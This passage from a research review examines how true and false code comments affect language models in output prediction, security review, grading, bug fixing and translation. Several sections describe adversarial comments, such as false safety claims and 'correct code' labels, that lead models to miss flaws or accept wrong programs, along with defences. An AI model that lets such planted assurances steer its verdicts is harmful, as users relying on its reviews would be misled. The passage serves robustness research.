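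| Model | Baseline accuracy | Generic comments | Print statements | False hints | Average reasoning tokens, without and with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −12.3 | −3.5 | −19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

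Every model in the table lost more accuracy to comments than to print statements, including on the short functions. Lam and colleagues infer that reasoning models treat comments as authoritative but correctly dismiss the text that print statements display. The ordinary models had no such general preference when answering directly.

At high reasoning effort, o3-mini answered all 479 questions correctly without hints but got 136 of them wrong with false hints. The false hints also lowered its score on the short functions by 13.1 points. More effort protected it from generic comments but made it more vulnerable to hints. With the same hints, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.3 points on the short functions and 0.6 on the LeetCode questions.

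Part of o3-mini's loss could be an artefact of the 20,000-token cap that Lam and colleagues set on its output, which it reached on at least one LeetCode question with a hint. But if it had reached the cap on all 136 lost questions, they alone would have raised the average above 5,600 tokens, and the average was 3,767. Many of the wrong answers must therefore have come from finished reasoning. Lam and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can amplify the confusion that a contradiction causes. This is difficult to check because OpenAI doesn't release o3-mini's full reasoning. o3-mini may also have tended to treat the hint as a reliable statement from the person who wrote the function, and longer reasoning may have given it more chances to defer to the hint.

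DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B kept their accuracy but used more tokens. On the LeetCode questions, a one-line hint made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 2.9 times as long on average and QwQ-32B's 2.4 times. Generic comments had a similar but milder effect. In the density test, QwQ-32B's reasoning grew from 1,391 tokens with no comments to 1,814 at full density. The reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model that Lam and colleagues prompted to reason step by step, shortened slightly, from 295 tokens to 275. They interpret this as a sign that the model sometimes reached its conclusion too early. That fits the content of the comments, since a model that treats a loop as decorative has less code to trace.

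In 4 of the 479 LeetCode questions with false hints, QwQ-32B's reasoning became uncontrolled and exceeded 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues examined one of these cases, in which the correct answer was −1 and the hint gave 12. QwQ-32B computed −1 early on, but its reasoning treated that result as doubtful once it reached the hint. It repeated the trace many times, tried to find a reading of the code that would produce 12, used brute-force enumeration, and generated fabricated explanations. By the end, it was producing only the word "Hmm", which it repeated more than 12,000 times. Lam and colleagues call this reasoning collapse.

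They also counted words such as "hmm", "wait" and "perhaps" in that trace. The running total grew roughly with the square of the trace's length, C(t) ≈ at², so the rate of such words, 2at, rose in proportion to the length so far. A steady rate would have given a straight line. The fit is very close (R² = 0.9991), but that is weaker evidence than it would be for most data, because a running total can only go up and tends to be smooth. The count also covers only one trace.

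Collapse occurred on only four questions (0.8%) and had little effect on QwQ-32B's accuracy, which fell by a net five questions. It matters more for cost, because a service that pays by the token would have spent about twenty times the usual amount on each of those four questions.

### Finding an input for a given output

Lam and colleagues also tested the reverse task on the 800 short functions, giving the models an output and asking for an input that produces it. False hints, which named a wrong input, lowered accuracy here too, by 12.6 points when the models answered directly and 7.9 when they reasoned. Reasoning barely reduced the loss for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which dropped 27 points with direct answers and 26 with reasoning.

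Generic false comments, however, raised average accuracy by 2.2 points when the models answered directly. Fourteen of the 17 models improved, with gains of almost 6 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B. With reasoning, the average gain shrank to 0.3 points.

The likely reason is that many inputs can lead to the same output. One of the functions removes a plus sign from a text if it finds one, and returns the rest. If the required output is `abc`, then `abc`, `+abc` and `ab+c` are all correct inputs. Suppose the loop that looks for the plus sign has a false comment describing it as "for clarity, not computation". A model that follows the comment will treat the function as returning its input unchanged and give `abc` as the input, which is right. If the task were to predict the output for `ab+c`, the same error would lead the model to answer `ab+c`, which is wrong.

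The comments thus encouraged the models to skip parts of the program that they could often skip safely. Lam and colleagues therefore don't treat the gains as evidence of understanding. The result also shows that a model's score can stay stable or rise even when the comments have influenced it. Where several answers are correct, a researcher would have to check whether the answers themselves changed.

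### Results for newer models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, applied the CodeCrash changes to newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The group overlaps with the one behind CodeCrash. They took new programs from GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, two websites with programming exercises, and masked the function names. The reasoning models reasoned before answering, while the other models answered directly. The following table shows 10 of the 16 models, with relative changes in accuracy:

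| Model | Mode | Baseline accuracy | Generic comments | Print statements | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 100.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 98.1% | −2.5% | −1.5% | −5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 94.7% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 98.6% | −4.9% | −3.4% | −3.4% |
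| o4-mini | Reasoning | 99.0% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 97.6% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Direct | 85.6% | −7.9% | −7.3% | −3.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 78.8% | −30.5% | −27.4% | −20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 72.6% | −31.1% | −27.2% | −33.8% |

The effect had disappeared for GPT-5. The scores in the table fit a test of about 208 questions, so GPT-5's loss of 0.5% under false hints amounts to one question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one fewer question correctly with generic comments and four fewer with false hints.

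Generic comments lowered accuracy by an average of 16.0% across all 16 models. Gao and colleagues report 20.0% in their text, but their results for the individual models average to 16.0%. This average doesn't describe a typical model, because the seven reasoning models lost 7.4% and the nine that answered directly lost 22.7%.

Reasoning alone was not enough to protect a model from misleading comments. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-235B lost 27.6% to generic comments, more than five times as much as the smaller Qwen3-32B. In the Qwen2.5 family, by contrast, larger models lost less. Both o3-mini and o4-mini were much more sensitive to comments than to print statements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided a large loss even when it answered directly.

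The two groups differ in both model and mode, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of better training. GPT-4.1 might have lost far less if it had reasoned, as GPT-4o did in CodeCrash. GPT-5's result was obtained with reasoning switched on. With little or no reasoning, a model has to guess more often, and a false comment may then have more influence.

The 23.2% from CodeCrash therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models. On short exercise programs, the best reasoning models of 2025 already ignored false comments almost completely, and stronger models have come out since. But the 2025 models also solved nearly all of the same programs without comments, so they seldom needed a shortcut. Even GPT-5.6 Sol made errors on the longer runs that Chen and colleagues tested. Programs that difficult, with a plausible wrong value in a comment, would be a much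 harder test of whether models have stopped relying on comments or just don't need them on easy programs.

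## Comments and the detection of security flaws

A false comment could make a model overlook a security flaw, for instance by describing an input as already checked. But in an experiment Thornton published in February 2026, false comments harmed flaw detection far less than they harmed output prediction in CodeCrash.

### One hundred flawed programs

Thornton wrote 100 programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, each with one known flaw. Most are 15 to 60 lines long, and they cover 91 types of flaw. A common type is SQL injection, where a program builds a database command by pasting in text from a user:

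```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

A user who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can change what the command does. The safe alternative, a parameterized query, sends the user's text separately from the command.

Every program came in five versions. The first had no comments, the second had accurate comments that pointed out the flaw, and the third had neutral comments. The fourth had misleading descriptions, such as a comment that called a query like the one above parameterized. The fifth had false safety claims, for example that a security team had already approved the code. These claims are false hints because they point to the verdict "no flaw".

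Five commercial models reviewed all five versions. Three open models reviewed only the version with no comments and the version with false safety claims. The table shows how often each model detected the flaw, and how many detections it lost or gained when the safety claims were present.

| Model | No comments | False safety claims | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
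| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The net changes range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 5. None is significant by the McNemar test (lowest p-value 0.22). Sonar Pro's result is the least reliable, because provider errors left only 75 usable pairs and the model could search the web.

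Thornton gave less attention to the misleading descriptions, but they may have done slightly more harm. All five commercial models detected fewer flaws with them than with neutral comments. DeepSeek Chat fell from 91% to 87% and Sonar Pro from 95% to 92%, while the other three fell by 1 or 2 points. The average loss is only about 2 points, and because the models reviewed the same programs, the five declines are weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Still, neutral comments are the better control for added text, and a small effect seems most likely in this comparison.

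### Testing the null result

One hundred programs are too few to rule out a small loss for any one model, but the eight models together provide 773 pairs of verdicts, with 48 losses and 53 gains. If the pairs were independent, the average change would lie between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 3. The true range is wider because the models judged the same programs, but it still excludes a loss close to the 13.5-point average that CodeCrash reports for generic false comments under direct answering.

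Although these averages are small, the commercial models changed their verdicts on about 6% of the pairs, and the open models on about 25%. Thornton gives the number of changed verdicts as 8 or fewer throughout, but the three open models each have between 22 and 29.

Some of these changes are probably noise. If a model has probability p of detecting a flaw on any one run, two runs on the same text disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 0.5. Llama's 23 changes are what one would expect if the comments had no effect and it detected the flaw half the time in 46 of the 100 programs, with consistent verdicts on the rest. Thornton considered one run per version enough, arguing that the leading models' verdicts hardly vary at a low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens).

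That assumption is doubtful. In *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, Rahman and Sakib (2026) gave models the same programs 100 times at temperature zero. On one program, gpt-oss-120b named the planted flaw in 51 runs and missed it in 49. Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever named the flaws when these programs had no comments, so those results don't show how consistent it is on flaws it sometimes finds.

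Some of the changes could also be real effects in opposite directions. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and changed the text around it, including its stated author. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 flawed functions only when the code was attributed to a junior developer and 15 others only when it was attributed to a security expert, a net difference of 3 out of 435.

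Another weakness is the scoring, in which Thornton counted a detection whenever a response contained at least one word or phrase from a list for that flaw. A response saying that a query poses no risk of SQL injection because the security team approved it could therefore count as a detection. Thornton argues that such errors cancel out because the same list applies with and without comments, but only the false comments add those words to the model's input. An audit of 74 responses found one that repeated a comment's words in this way, among 14 responses to more elaborate false comments. The audit reports no rate for the simpler safety claims, on which the main result depends.

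Thornton also included no secure programs, so a model that lists every common flaw for every program would score very well, and false comments couldn't lower its score much. Rahman and Sakib found this kind of over-flagging when they tested six model configurations on four flawed versions and one secure version of a program for moving assets between blockchains. Without comments, five configurations flagged at least 97% of the flawed inputs, but they also flagged at least 93% of the secure ones. Across all six, the models named the planted flaw in only 24% of runs. Thornton's keyword rule is stricter than counting flagged programs, but less strict than checking each diagnosis.

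Finally, short synthetic programs may be easier to review than real ones. Shahriar and colleagues used real C and C++ functions, and their results for GPT-5.2 agree with Thornton's. Telling the model that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe changed its detection rate by only 0.25 points, but the same statement lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about 12. Thornton's result therefore may not generalize to all real code, or from Claude Opus 4.6 to related models.

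### The apparent benefit of security-themed comments

Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of false comment: invented review records, long explanations of harmless code, and references to real security standards. Detection appeared to rise by 2 to 11 points. Any mention of security, even in a false comment, may make a model more likely to detect flaws.

Most of the rise comes from the choice of programs. Thornton added these comments only to the first 30 programs, which included no Java, the language in which the models missed the most flaws. Without comments, GPT-5.2 detected 93% of flaws in the full set and 100% in those 30 programs, and it also detected 100% in the 30 programs when they had invented review records.

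Without comments, the five commercial models detected an average of 98.0% of the flaws in these 30 programs and 90.5% in the other 70. They missed so few flaws in the 30 programs that this subset could hardly show a benefit from comments even if one existed. Comments did very little harm to detection in the subset, but 30 programs are too few to rule out a modest loss.

### Removing comments and adding analyser findings

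One defence against false comments is to delete all comments before the review. When Thornton did this, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. Thornton concludes that deletion hurts weaker models by removing helpful context.

The evidence for this is weak. Deleting the comments recreates the version without comments, on which DeepSeek Chat had already scored 89%. The 4-point difference is the same one shown in the table above. It comes from five gains and one loss, which could easily be chance. The deleted comments were also false, so it would be odd to call them helpful context. There are good reasons to keep accurate comments, but they don't come from this test.

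Thornton's best defence used a static analyser, a conventional tool that examines code without running it. Thornton gave the model the tool's findings and asked it to verify them. Here are the average detection rates for four commercial models:

| Defence | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Adding static-analysis findings | 96.9% |
| Reviewing twice, with and without comments, and combining the detections | 96.1% |
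| Warning the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% |
| Deleting all comments | 93.2% |

Thornton compares these rates with 92.5% for no defence, but that comparison seems to repeat the subset problem. The runs work out at about 290 per model and defence, which fits two kinds of false comment on all 100 programs plus the three elaborate kinds on the 30 easier ones. The 92.5% comes from the full set alone, so the rates are more comparable with each other than with that baseline.

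The static analyser also had an unusual advantage, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could find every flaw in the set. Its findings could therefore direct the model to the right line. In real projects, analysers miss flaws and raise false alarms, and Thornton didn't measure how often the model accepted a false alarm.

Liu and Gao (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026) ran a harder test on real C and C++ functions from before and after security fixes. They wrote an analyser that lists risky operations, the checks that protect them and any checks that seem to be missing. Giving models all of its true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +7. Static analysis can still help when it finds something the model would have missed, but Thornton's programs were nearly ideal for static analysis.

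Wrong notes did more harm when they gave false assurance than when they raised false alarms. Notes claiming that a missing check was present lowered detection by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms about fixed code did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. Developers who build pipelines that pass an analyser's findings to a model should therefore be most careful with statements that something is safe.

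Instructions to distrust comments gave mixed results. With Thornton's ordinary prompt, the commercial models had 14 new misses after false safety claims were added. Telling the models to treat all comments as untrusted reduced these to 4, while imposing a fixed review procedure reduced them to 10. Liu and Gao reworded the analyser's assurances as claims to verify. When the assurances were false, this raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but by only 7 on new functions, where the gain was no longer significant.

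Liu and Gao got better results by having a model check each comment against the code in a separate step, then showing the reviewing model which comments the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised DeepSeek's detection rate from 54% to 66% when comments falsely described the code as safe. A Qwen model's rate rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance.

### Why output prediction suffered more

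The two experiments used different sets of models, and some of Thornton's were much newer, but both included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. In CodeCrash, generic false comments led each of these two models to give about 15% fewer correct answers when answering directly. In Thornton's experiment, their net changes in flaw detection were −1 and +2 points. Model differences therefore can't fully explain the difference in results. However, Thornton's prompt asked for a written finding, which may have allowed more analysis than a bare answer.

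It may matter more that many flaws have a recognizable pattern. A query assembled from pieces of text looks dangerous regardless of the comment next to it, whereas nothing about a loop's appearance shows that its result will be 7. Shahriar and colleagues provide some support for this. They divided flaws into those with visible signatures, such as freeing the same memory twice, and those that require tracking what the program does, such as a possible division by zero. Information about the author changed detection by an average of 8.6 points for the first group and 17.0 for the second. The result of an earlier scan changed it by 10.5 and 16.8 points.

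Static analysers could find every flaw in Thornton's set, so many of them probably have recognizable patterns. The flaws that commercial models missed most often in code without comments required more analysis. One depended on a file changing between being checked and being used, and another on how long a password comparison takes. But recognizable patterns don't always keep a model from being misled. When Shahriar and colleagues told models that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays, detection fell by similar amounts for both kinds of flaw.

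Thornton also suggests that models compare comments with the code and reject false ones, which they can do but often don't. When Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances. During an ordinary review, it disputed a false assurance in only about 28% of its answers by a conservative count, compared with 80% for false alarms. Liu and Gao think an alarm leads the model to look for the missing check, while an assurance leads it to move on.

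Checkability also explains Thornton's own results poorly. The code contradicts a comment that calls an unsafe query parameterized, but it can't show whether a security team approved the program. Claims of approval should therefore have done more damage, but if anything they did less. The false hints in CodeCrash still misled many models, even though they could be checked by working through the function.

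Models do use comments, so the null result must have another cause. When Rahman and Sakib restored the original comments to their blockchain programs, correct diagnoses rose from 24% to 60% of runs, mainly where the comments revealed the flaw. Llama 3.3 70B went from 1 correct diagnosis in 400 runs to 188. A comment that points to a flaw helps the model find it, while a false safety claim conflicts with a flaw that the model may already recognize.

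Thornton also used the same false comments for every model. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, July 2026) reported that four detectors were highly susceptible to false safety claims tailored to them. Thornton's result is therefore reassuring about stale or carelessly wrong comments, but much less so about a determined attacker. Recognizable flaws and untailored comments together seem to best explain the contrast with CodeCrash, though nobody has tested both tasks on the same programs with the same comments.

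### Models that grade code

Developers also use models to grade programs, which means deciding whether a program solves a given task. Here a very crude comment was enough to change many verdicts. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect solutions to beginner programming problems in five languages. They removed all comments, then added the words "correct code" at the top of each program. These are the results for Python:

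| Model | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 63.1% → 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 63.5% → 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 80.7% → 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 83.5% → 58.1% |

The comment made every model accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. This raised accuracy on correct programs and lowered it on incorrect ones, so average accuracy over both groups changed by less than 5 points for each model and rose for two of them.

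Adding a line of text doesn't by itself explain the shift. Comments suggesting that an expert wrote the program changed the rejection rate for wrong Python programs by at most 3.3 points. Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect to "correct code", lowering the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 84.7% to 60.5%.

Written step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent the bias in these tests. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked to write test cases before grading, the bias lowered its rejection rate for wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but the model also became less accurate on programs without comments. These models are all old, and the effect may differ in size in current ones. A wrong solution to a programming problem often looks just like a right one, and this difference from Thornton's task fits the explanation based on recognizable patterns.

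Deleting comments is a better defence when a model grades programs than when it reviews them for security flaws. The grader receives the task description separately, so deletion removes little that it needs, and a program's author has a motive to praise it in the comments. But deletion doesn't help when the praise is outside the code. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) attached notes to pairs of programs and asked models to choose the better one. A note crediting one answer with rich formatting and engaging trivia lowered a GPT-based grader's accuracy on generated tests from 77% to 63%.

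## Where comments carry useful information

Deleting every comment protects a model from false ones, but it also removes information that some tasks need and only comments contain. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function whose only line sorts a list of strings. Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones, so `Zoe` comes before `adam`. The function is correct if the programmer wanted that order, but it has a bug if the programmer wanted to ignore case.

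### Fixing bugs with and without comments

Vitale and colleagues collected 116,372 pairs of Java methods, each a buggy version and its fix, from changes that programmers made on GitHub between 2011 and 2017. Only about a fifth of the methods had comments, and many of the comments were poor, so the researchers deleted them all. They then had GPT-3.5 write five one-sentence comments for each method: what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it, and what conditions it satisfies.

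They then trained two small models, CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion), to fix buggy methods. They trained each model once with comments and once without, and tested each version on 11,637 other methods, both with and without comments. The table shows how often the model's repair exactly matched the programmer's fix.

| Model | Comments in training | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
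|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | No | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | Yes | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | No | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Yes | 5.09% | 12.77% |

The rates are low partly because a valid fix with different wording counts as a failure. Having comments in both training and testing tripled CodeT5+'s repair rate and more than doubled DeepSeek-Coder's. When the test had no comments, the models trained with them did about half a percentage point worse than the others, so depending on comments did little harm. GPT-4.1, with no extra training, improved from 6.11% to 8.63% when given the comments.

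These gains are probably larger than a programmer would see in practice, because GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the fixed code. A sentence about how the fixed method works can come close to describing the missing line. When the researchers removed these descriptions of the implementation and retrained CodeT5+, its repair rate was about 6.2%, still 91% above the original 3.26%, so a little under half of the gain remained.

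Comments written from the buggy code, which is all an automatic tool would have, didn't help. CodeT5+ scored 2.67% with them after training on comments, compared with 2.78% with no comments and 9.80% with comments based on the fix. Both kinds of comment had the same format, so the gain from the fix-based comments must have come from the information they contained about the correct behaviour.

A partly wrong comment could also lead the model to a wrong fix. In one case, a comment described the method as catching exceptions "to set in the event", and the model's fix kept an assignment to the event that it should have removed. When the researchers deleted that part of the comment, the model produced the correct fix.

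There is less evidence on bug detection, which is closer to predicting a program property. *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) reports that most of its models did better overall after training on commented code. Comments helped one model find more bugs, though they also made it worse at telling buggy code from sound code.

### Comments that models write while generating code

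Models also write comments, which become part of their input as they generate the rest of the program. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and found no clear link between how much a model commented and how well it did. Comments made up 0.1% of one model's output and 71.4% of another's, yet both solved about 81% of the problems.

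Pan and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the comments had any effect, because a comparison between models can't show this. Three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, solved each problem and began their solutions with a block of comments explaining the method. The researchers kept only this block, placed it at the start of a weaker model's answer, and let that model continue. They did this with four weaker models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, which gives 12 pairings.

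In one of the problems, the program must count the words someone might have meant to type, given that they may have held down one key too long. For `aabbb` the answer is four: `aabbb`, `abbb`, `aabb` and `aab`. Without help, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the letter groups, which would have given 2 × 3 = 6. The stronger model wrote comments explaining that the program should add up the extra letters in each group and then add one, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. With those comments, Qwen3-8B wrote a correct program.

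Pan and colleagues then varied the text while keeping its form. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the same model on the same problems without an added block:

| Text at the start of the answer | Average change in problems solved |
|---|---|
| Comments from a correct solution | +17.2 |
| The same comments with their lines shuffled | +11.7 |
| Comments from a failed solution | +0.1 |
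| Random text of equal length | −17.9 |
| Comments for a different problem | −20.8 |

Added length does not explain the gain, since the same amount of random text made the results much worse. In another test, cutting the correct comments to roughly half their length changed the results by only −2.7 points for one model and +3.4 for another, while making the comments vague lowered them by 7.0 and 5.3 points.

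The harm is harder to attribute, because comments for a different problem did only 2.9 points more damage than random text. Most of the loss may come from having any unrelated text in that position. The extra damage seems real, since across all pairings 946 attempts succeeded only with random text and 650 only with the other problem's comments. The models evidently followed some of the misplaced advice. But an unrelated passage at the start of a model's own answer is stranger than a false comment in a program it receives, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much of the loss in CodeCrash came from added text.

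The row for failed solutions is weak evidence because the weaker models could hardly solve those problems anyway, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Pan and colleagues therefore had a model change one essential step in correct comments, leaving most of the lines as they were. With Gemini's comments, this single error turned an average gain of 17.9 points into a loss of 0.6.

They repeated the main comparison in Java and C#, where the models had to write a class inside a real project. Most individual changes were too small to be conclusive. But in Java overall, 75 attempts succeeded only with the correct comments, and 9 succeeded only with comments for a different task.

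Asking a model to write more comments helped less than giving it correct ones. Among the four weaker models, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly under any of nine commenting instructions, and it gained 4.4 points, about a quarter of what it gained from a stronger model's correct comments. Forbidding comments could lower scores substantially. Gemma-4-E4B fell from 53.7% to 39.2% and GPT-5.4 Nano from 59.6% to 46.1%. Both normally write many comments and may use them to work out a method before writing the code.

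### Changing how strongly a model represents comments

In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) tested whether models use comments by changing the models' internal activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing a program. They used three models from one family, each with 32 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Coder for code, the general Qwen2.5, and the reasoning model QwQ.

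They began with Java files from popular open-source projects and made a second copy of each file without its comments. They ran both copies through a model and recorded the activations for the last token, the only one whose activations can reflect the whole file. At each of the model's 64 layers, this gives a list of numbers, e. A simple classifier then learned to estimate the probability that the file had comments:

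P(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Here w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Moving e in the direction of w raises P, and moving it the opposite way lowers P. This direction, v = w/|w|, is the concept activation vector. Fifteen pairs of files were enough for a typical layer's classifier to be right more than 90% of the time.

To suppress the concept, Imani and colleagues replaced e with e + εv, choosing the smallest step that brought P down to 0.01. To strengthen it, they brought P up to 0.99. For a target probability t, the step is

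ε = [ln(t / (1 − t)) − (w · e + b)] / |w|

If w · e + b is 2, for instance, the classifier's predicted probability of comments is 88%. With |w| = 4 and t = 0.01, the step is (−4.6 − 2)/4, or about −1.65. The researchers applied such steps at every layer where the classifier was more than 84% accurate.

They measured the effect on three tasks: translation (converting a Java program into another language), completion (filling in missing code), and refinement (revising code in response to a reviewer's remarks). They scored refinement with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of tokens the answer shares with the expected one. The trimmed version of BLEU ignores extra text before and after the code. The translation results below are for Java to Python.

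| Task | Model | Comments present: before → after suppressing | Comments deleted: before → after strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, correct out of 43 | Coder | 22 → 23 | 20 → 26 |
| | General | 17 → 21 | 18 → 22 |
| | QwQ | 33 → 37 | 36 → 30 |
| Completion, exact out of 281 | Coder | 39 → 37 | 36 → 29 |
| | General | 51 → 51 | 45 → 48 |
| | QwQ | 39 → 37 | 32 → 33 |
| Refinement, BLEU | Coder | 70.5 → 45.9 | 57.5 → 44.8 |
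| | General | 82.8 → 66.3 | 62.9 → 68.6 |
| | QwQ | 72.9 → 8.3 | 59.8 → 7.0 |
| Refinement, trimmed BLEU | Coder | 81.0 → 81.9 | 62.9 → 81.9 |
| | General | 86.7 → 81.1 | 64.7 → 82.3 |
| | QwQ | 77.8 → 77.9 | 61.1 → 55.2 |

Suppressing the concept improved translation for all three models and slightly worsened completion for two. In refinement, it lowered every ordinary BLEU score, with the largest drop for QwQ. Imani and colleagues conclude that comments help or hurt depending on the task and the model, with effects ranging from −90% to +67%.

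Both of those extremes are much less impressive than they sound. The 67% gain came from suppressing one type of comment in 12 programs, which raised the general model's correct translations from 3 to 5. The 90% loss was in QwQ's BLEU score on 17 refinement examples, where QwQ had added a lot of text around the code. The code itself had apparently not got worse, since the trimmed score on the same examples went up. The number of exactly correct refinements didn't change in any condition.

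The experiment also lacks a comparison with random directions. In translation, two models improved when the researchers suppressed the concept in commented code and also when they strengthened it in code without comments. Comments might work that way, but perhaps steering that strongly in almost any direction would have changed a few answers. Imani and colleagues considered such a control unnecessary because earlier studies had successfully steered models with the same method. Those studies dealt with other concepts, such as the safety of a prompt, so they don't show whether random directions would have had a similar effect here.

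The plainest evidence is in the starting values of the table's last two columns, which show the effect of deleting the comments. In completion, all three models did better with comments, by 3, 6 and 7 answers out of 281. Programmers wrote these comments for their own purposes, so this small benefit is more representative of everyday code than the large gains in bug fixing. In translation, the differences were small, with comments helping in some cases and hurting in others.

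### Translation on a larger scale

Forty-three programs are too few to show whether comments help translation. Gupta, Meena and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation*, produced more than 80,000 translations of 1,100 programs between five languages. They also found that comments helped in some cases and hurt in others. The change in the number of successful translations ranged from a 90% fall to a 435% rise, although both extremes started from success rates of 10% or less.

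The results depended heavily on which model had written the comments. GPT-4o mini correctly translated 62% of the Python programs into Java when they had no comments, about 96% when it had written the comments itself, and about 54% when the weaker Mistral 7B had written them.

One program shows how an accurate comment can help. If a list contains exactly one odd number, the program prints that number's position. Otherwise, it prints the position of the first even number. The model Granite produced a Java version that used position 0 to mean "no odd number found", so it failed on the list 1, 2, 2, where the odd number is in position 0. When the source included the comment "Check if there is exactly one odd number in the list", Granite's version counted the odd numbers and passed every test.

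Accurate comments can also mislead a model if it takes a word in them for part of the code. Another program printed a rectangle of zeros and ones row by row without storing it, and its comments correctly called the rectangle a grid. CodeLlama's translation created a variable called `grid` with room for 100 rows and 100 columns, and crashed on larger inputs. Without the comments, CodeLlama translated the program correctly.

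Programmers' own comments helped less than those written by models. On 200 Java programs, the original comments raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's translation success rate by 6%, while short comments from GPT-4o mini raised it by 19%. The original comments were about four times as long and often covered side issues such as possible errors. When GPT-4o mini did the translating, the original comments lowered its success rate by 2%.

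### When a comment adds to what the code shows

How useful a comment is to a model depends largely on what else the model can see. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) tested this with written descriptions of source files. When a model had to fix a problem without seeing the file, it passed 8% of the tests on average with no description and 71% with a good one. The benefit disappeared when models could read the code. On 58 tasks, a model solved 33 without a description and 29 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

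Descriptions did help when the model could see the code, if they supplied a rule that the code lacked. One program checked access rules in the order it received them, but its author wanted them sorted by priority, with refusals taking precedence in a tie. A small model failed all three attempts to add a method that followed the intended rule, but succeeded in all three when the description stated the rule. Documentation that accurately described the existing behaviour did not help.

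So the positive results only partly answer the charge that comments are a spurious cue. Comments are legitimate evidence in bug fixing and when the relevant code is out of view, and a comment that reveals a security flaw can help a model that would otherwise overlook it. But if a model can see a whole program and has to predict its output, a true comment adds no fact that the code doesn't already determine. It can only save the model some work, and a model that accepts it without checking is still using a shortcut.

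The shortcut may nevertheless pay off on average. Suppose that true comments raise accuracy by g points, false ones lower it by l points, and a share f of the comments is false. Using comments then helps as long as

f < g / (g + l)

With Pan and colleagues' figures for correct comments and comments on a different problem, a model would do better by ignoring all comments only if more than 17.2/(17.2 + 20.8), or about 45%, of them were false. That number applies only to their unusual set-up, but false comments would have to be very common in ordinary software for a model with similar gains and losses to benefit from ignoring them all. CodeCrash made every inserted comment false, so it measured only the loss. Vitale and colleagues did nearly the opposite. Neither experiment shows how often comments are false in the code a model will actually process, and an attacker who writes the comments can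 choose how many are false.

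## Keywords and operators as cues to what a program does

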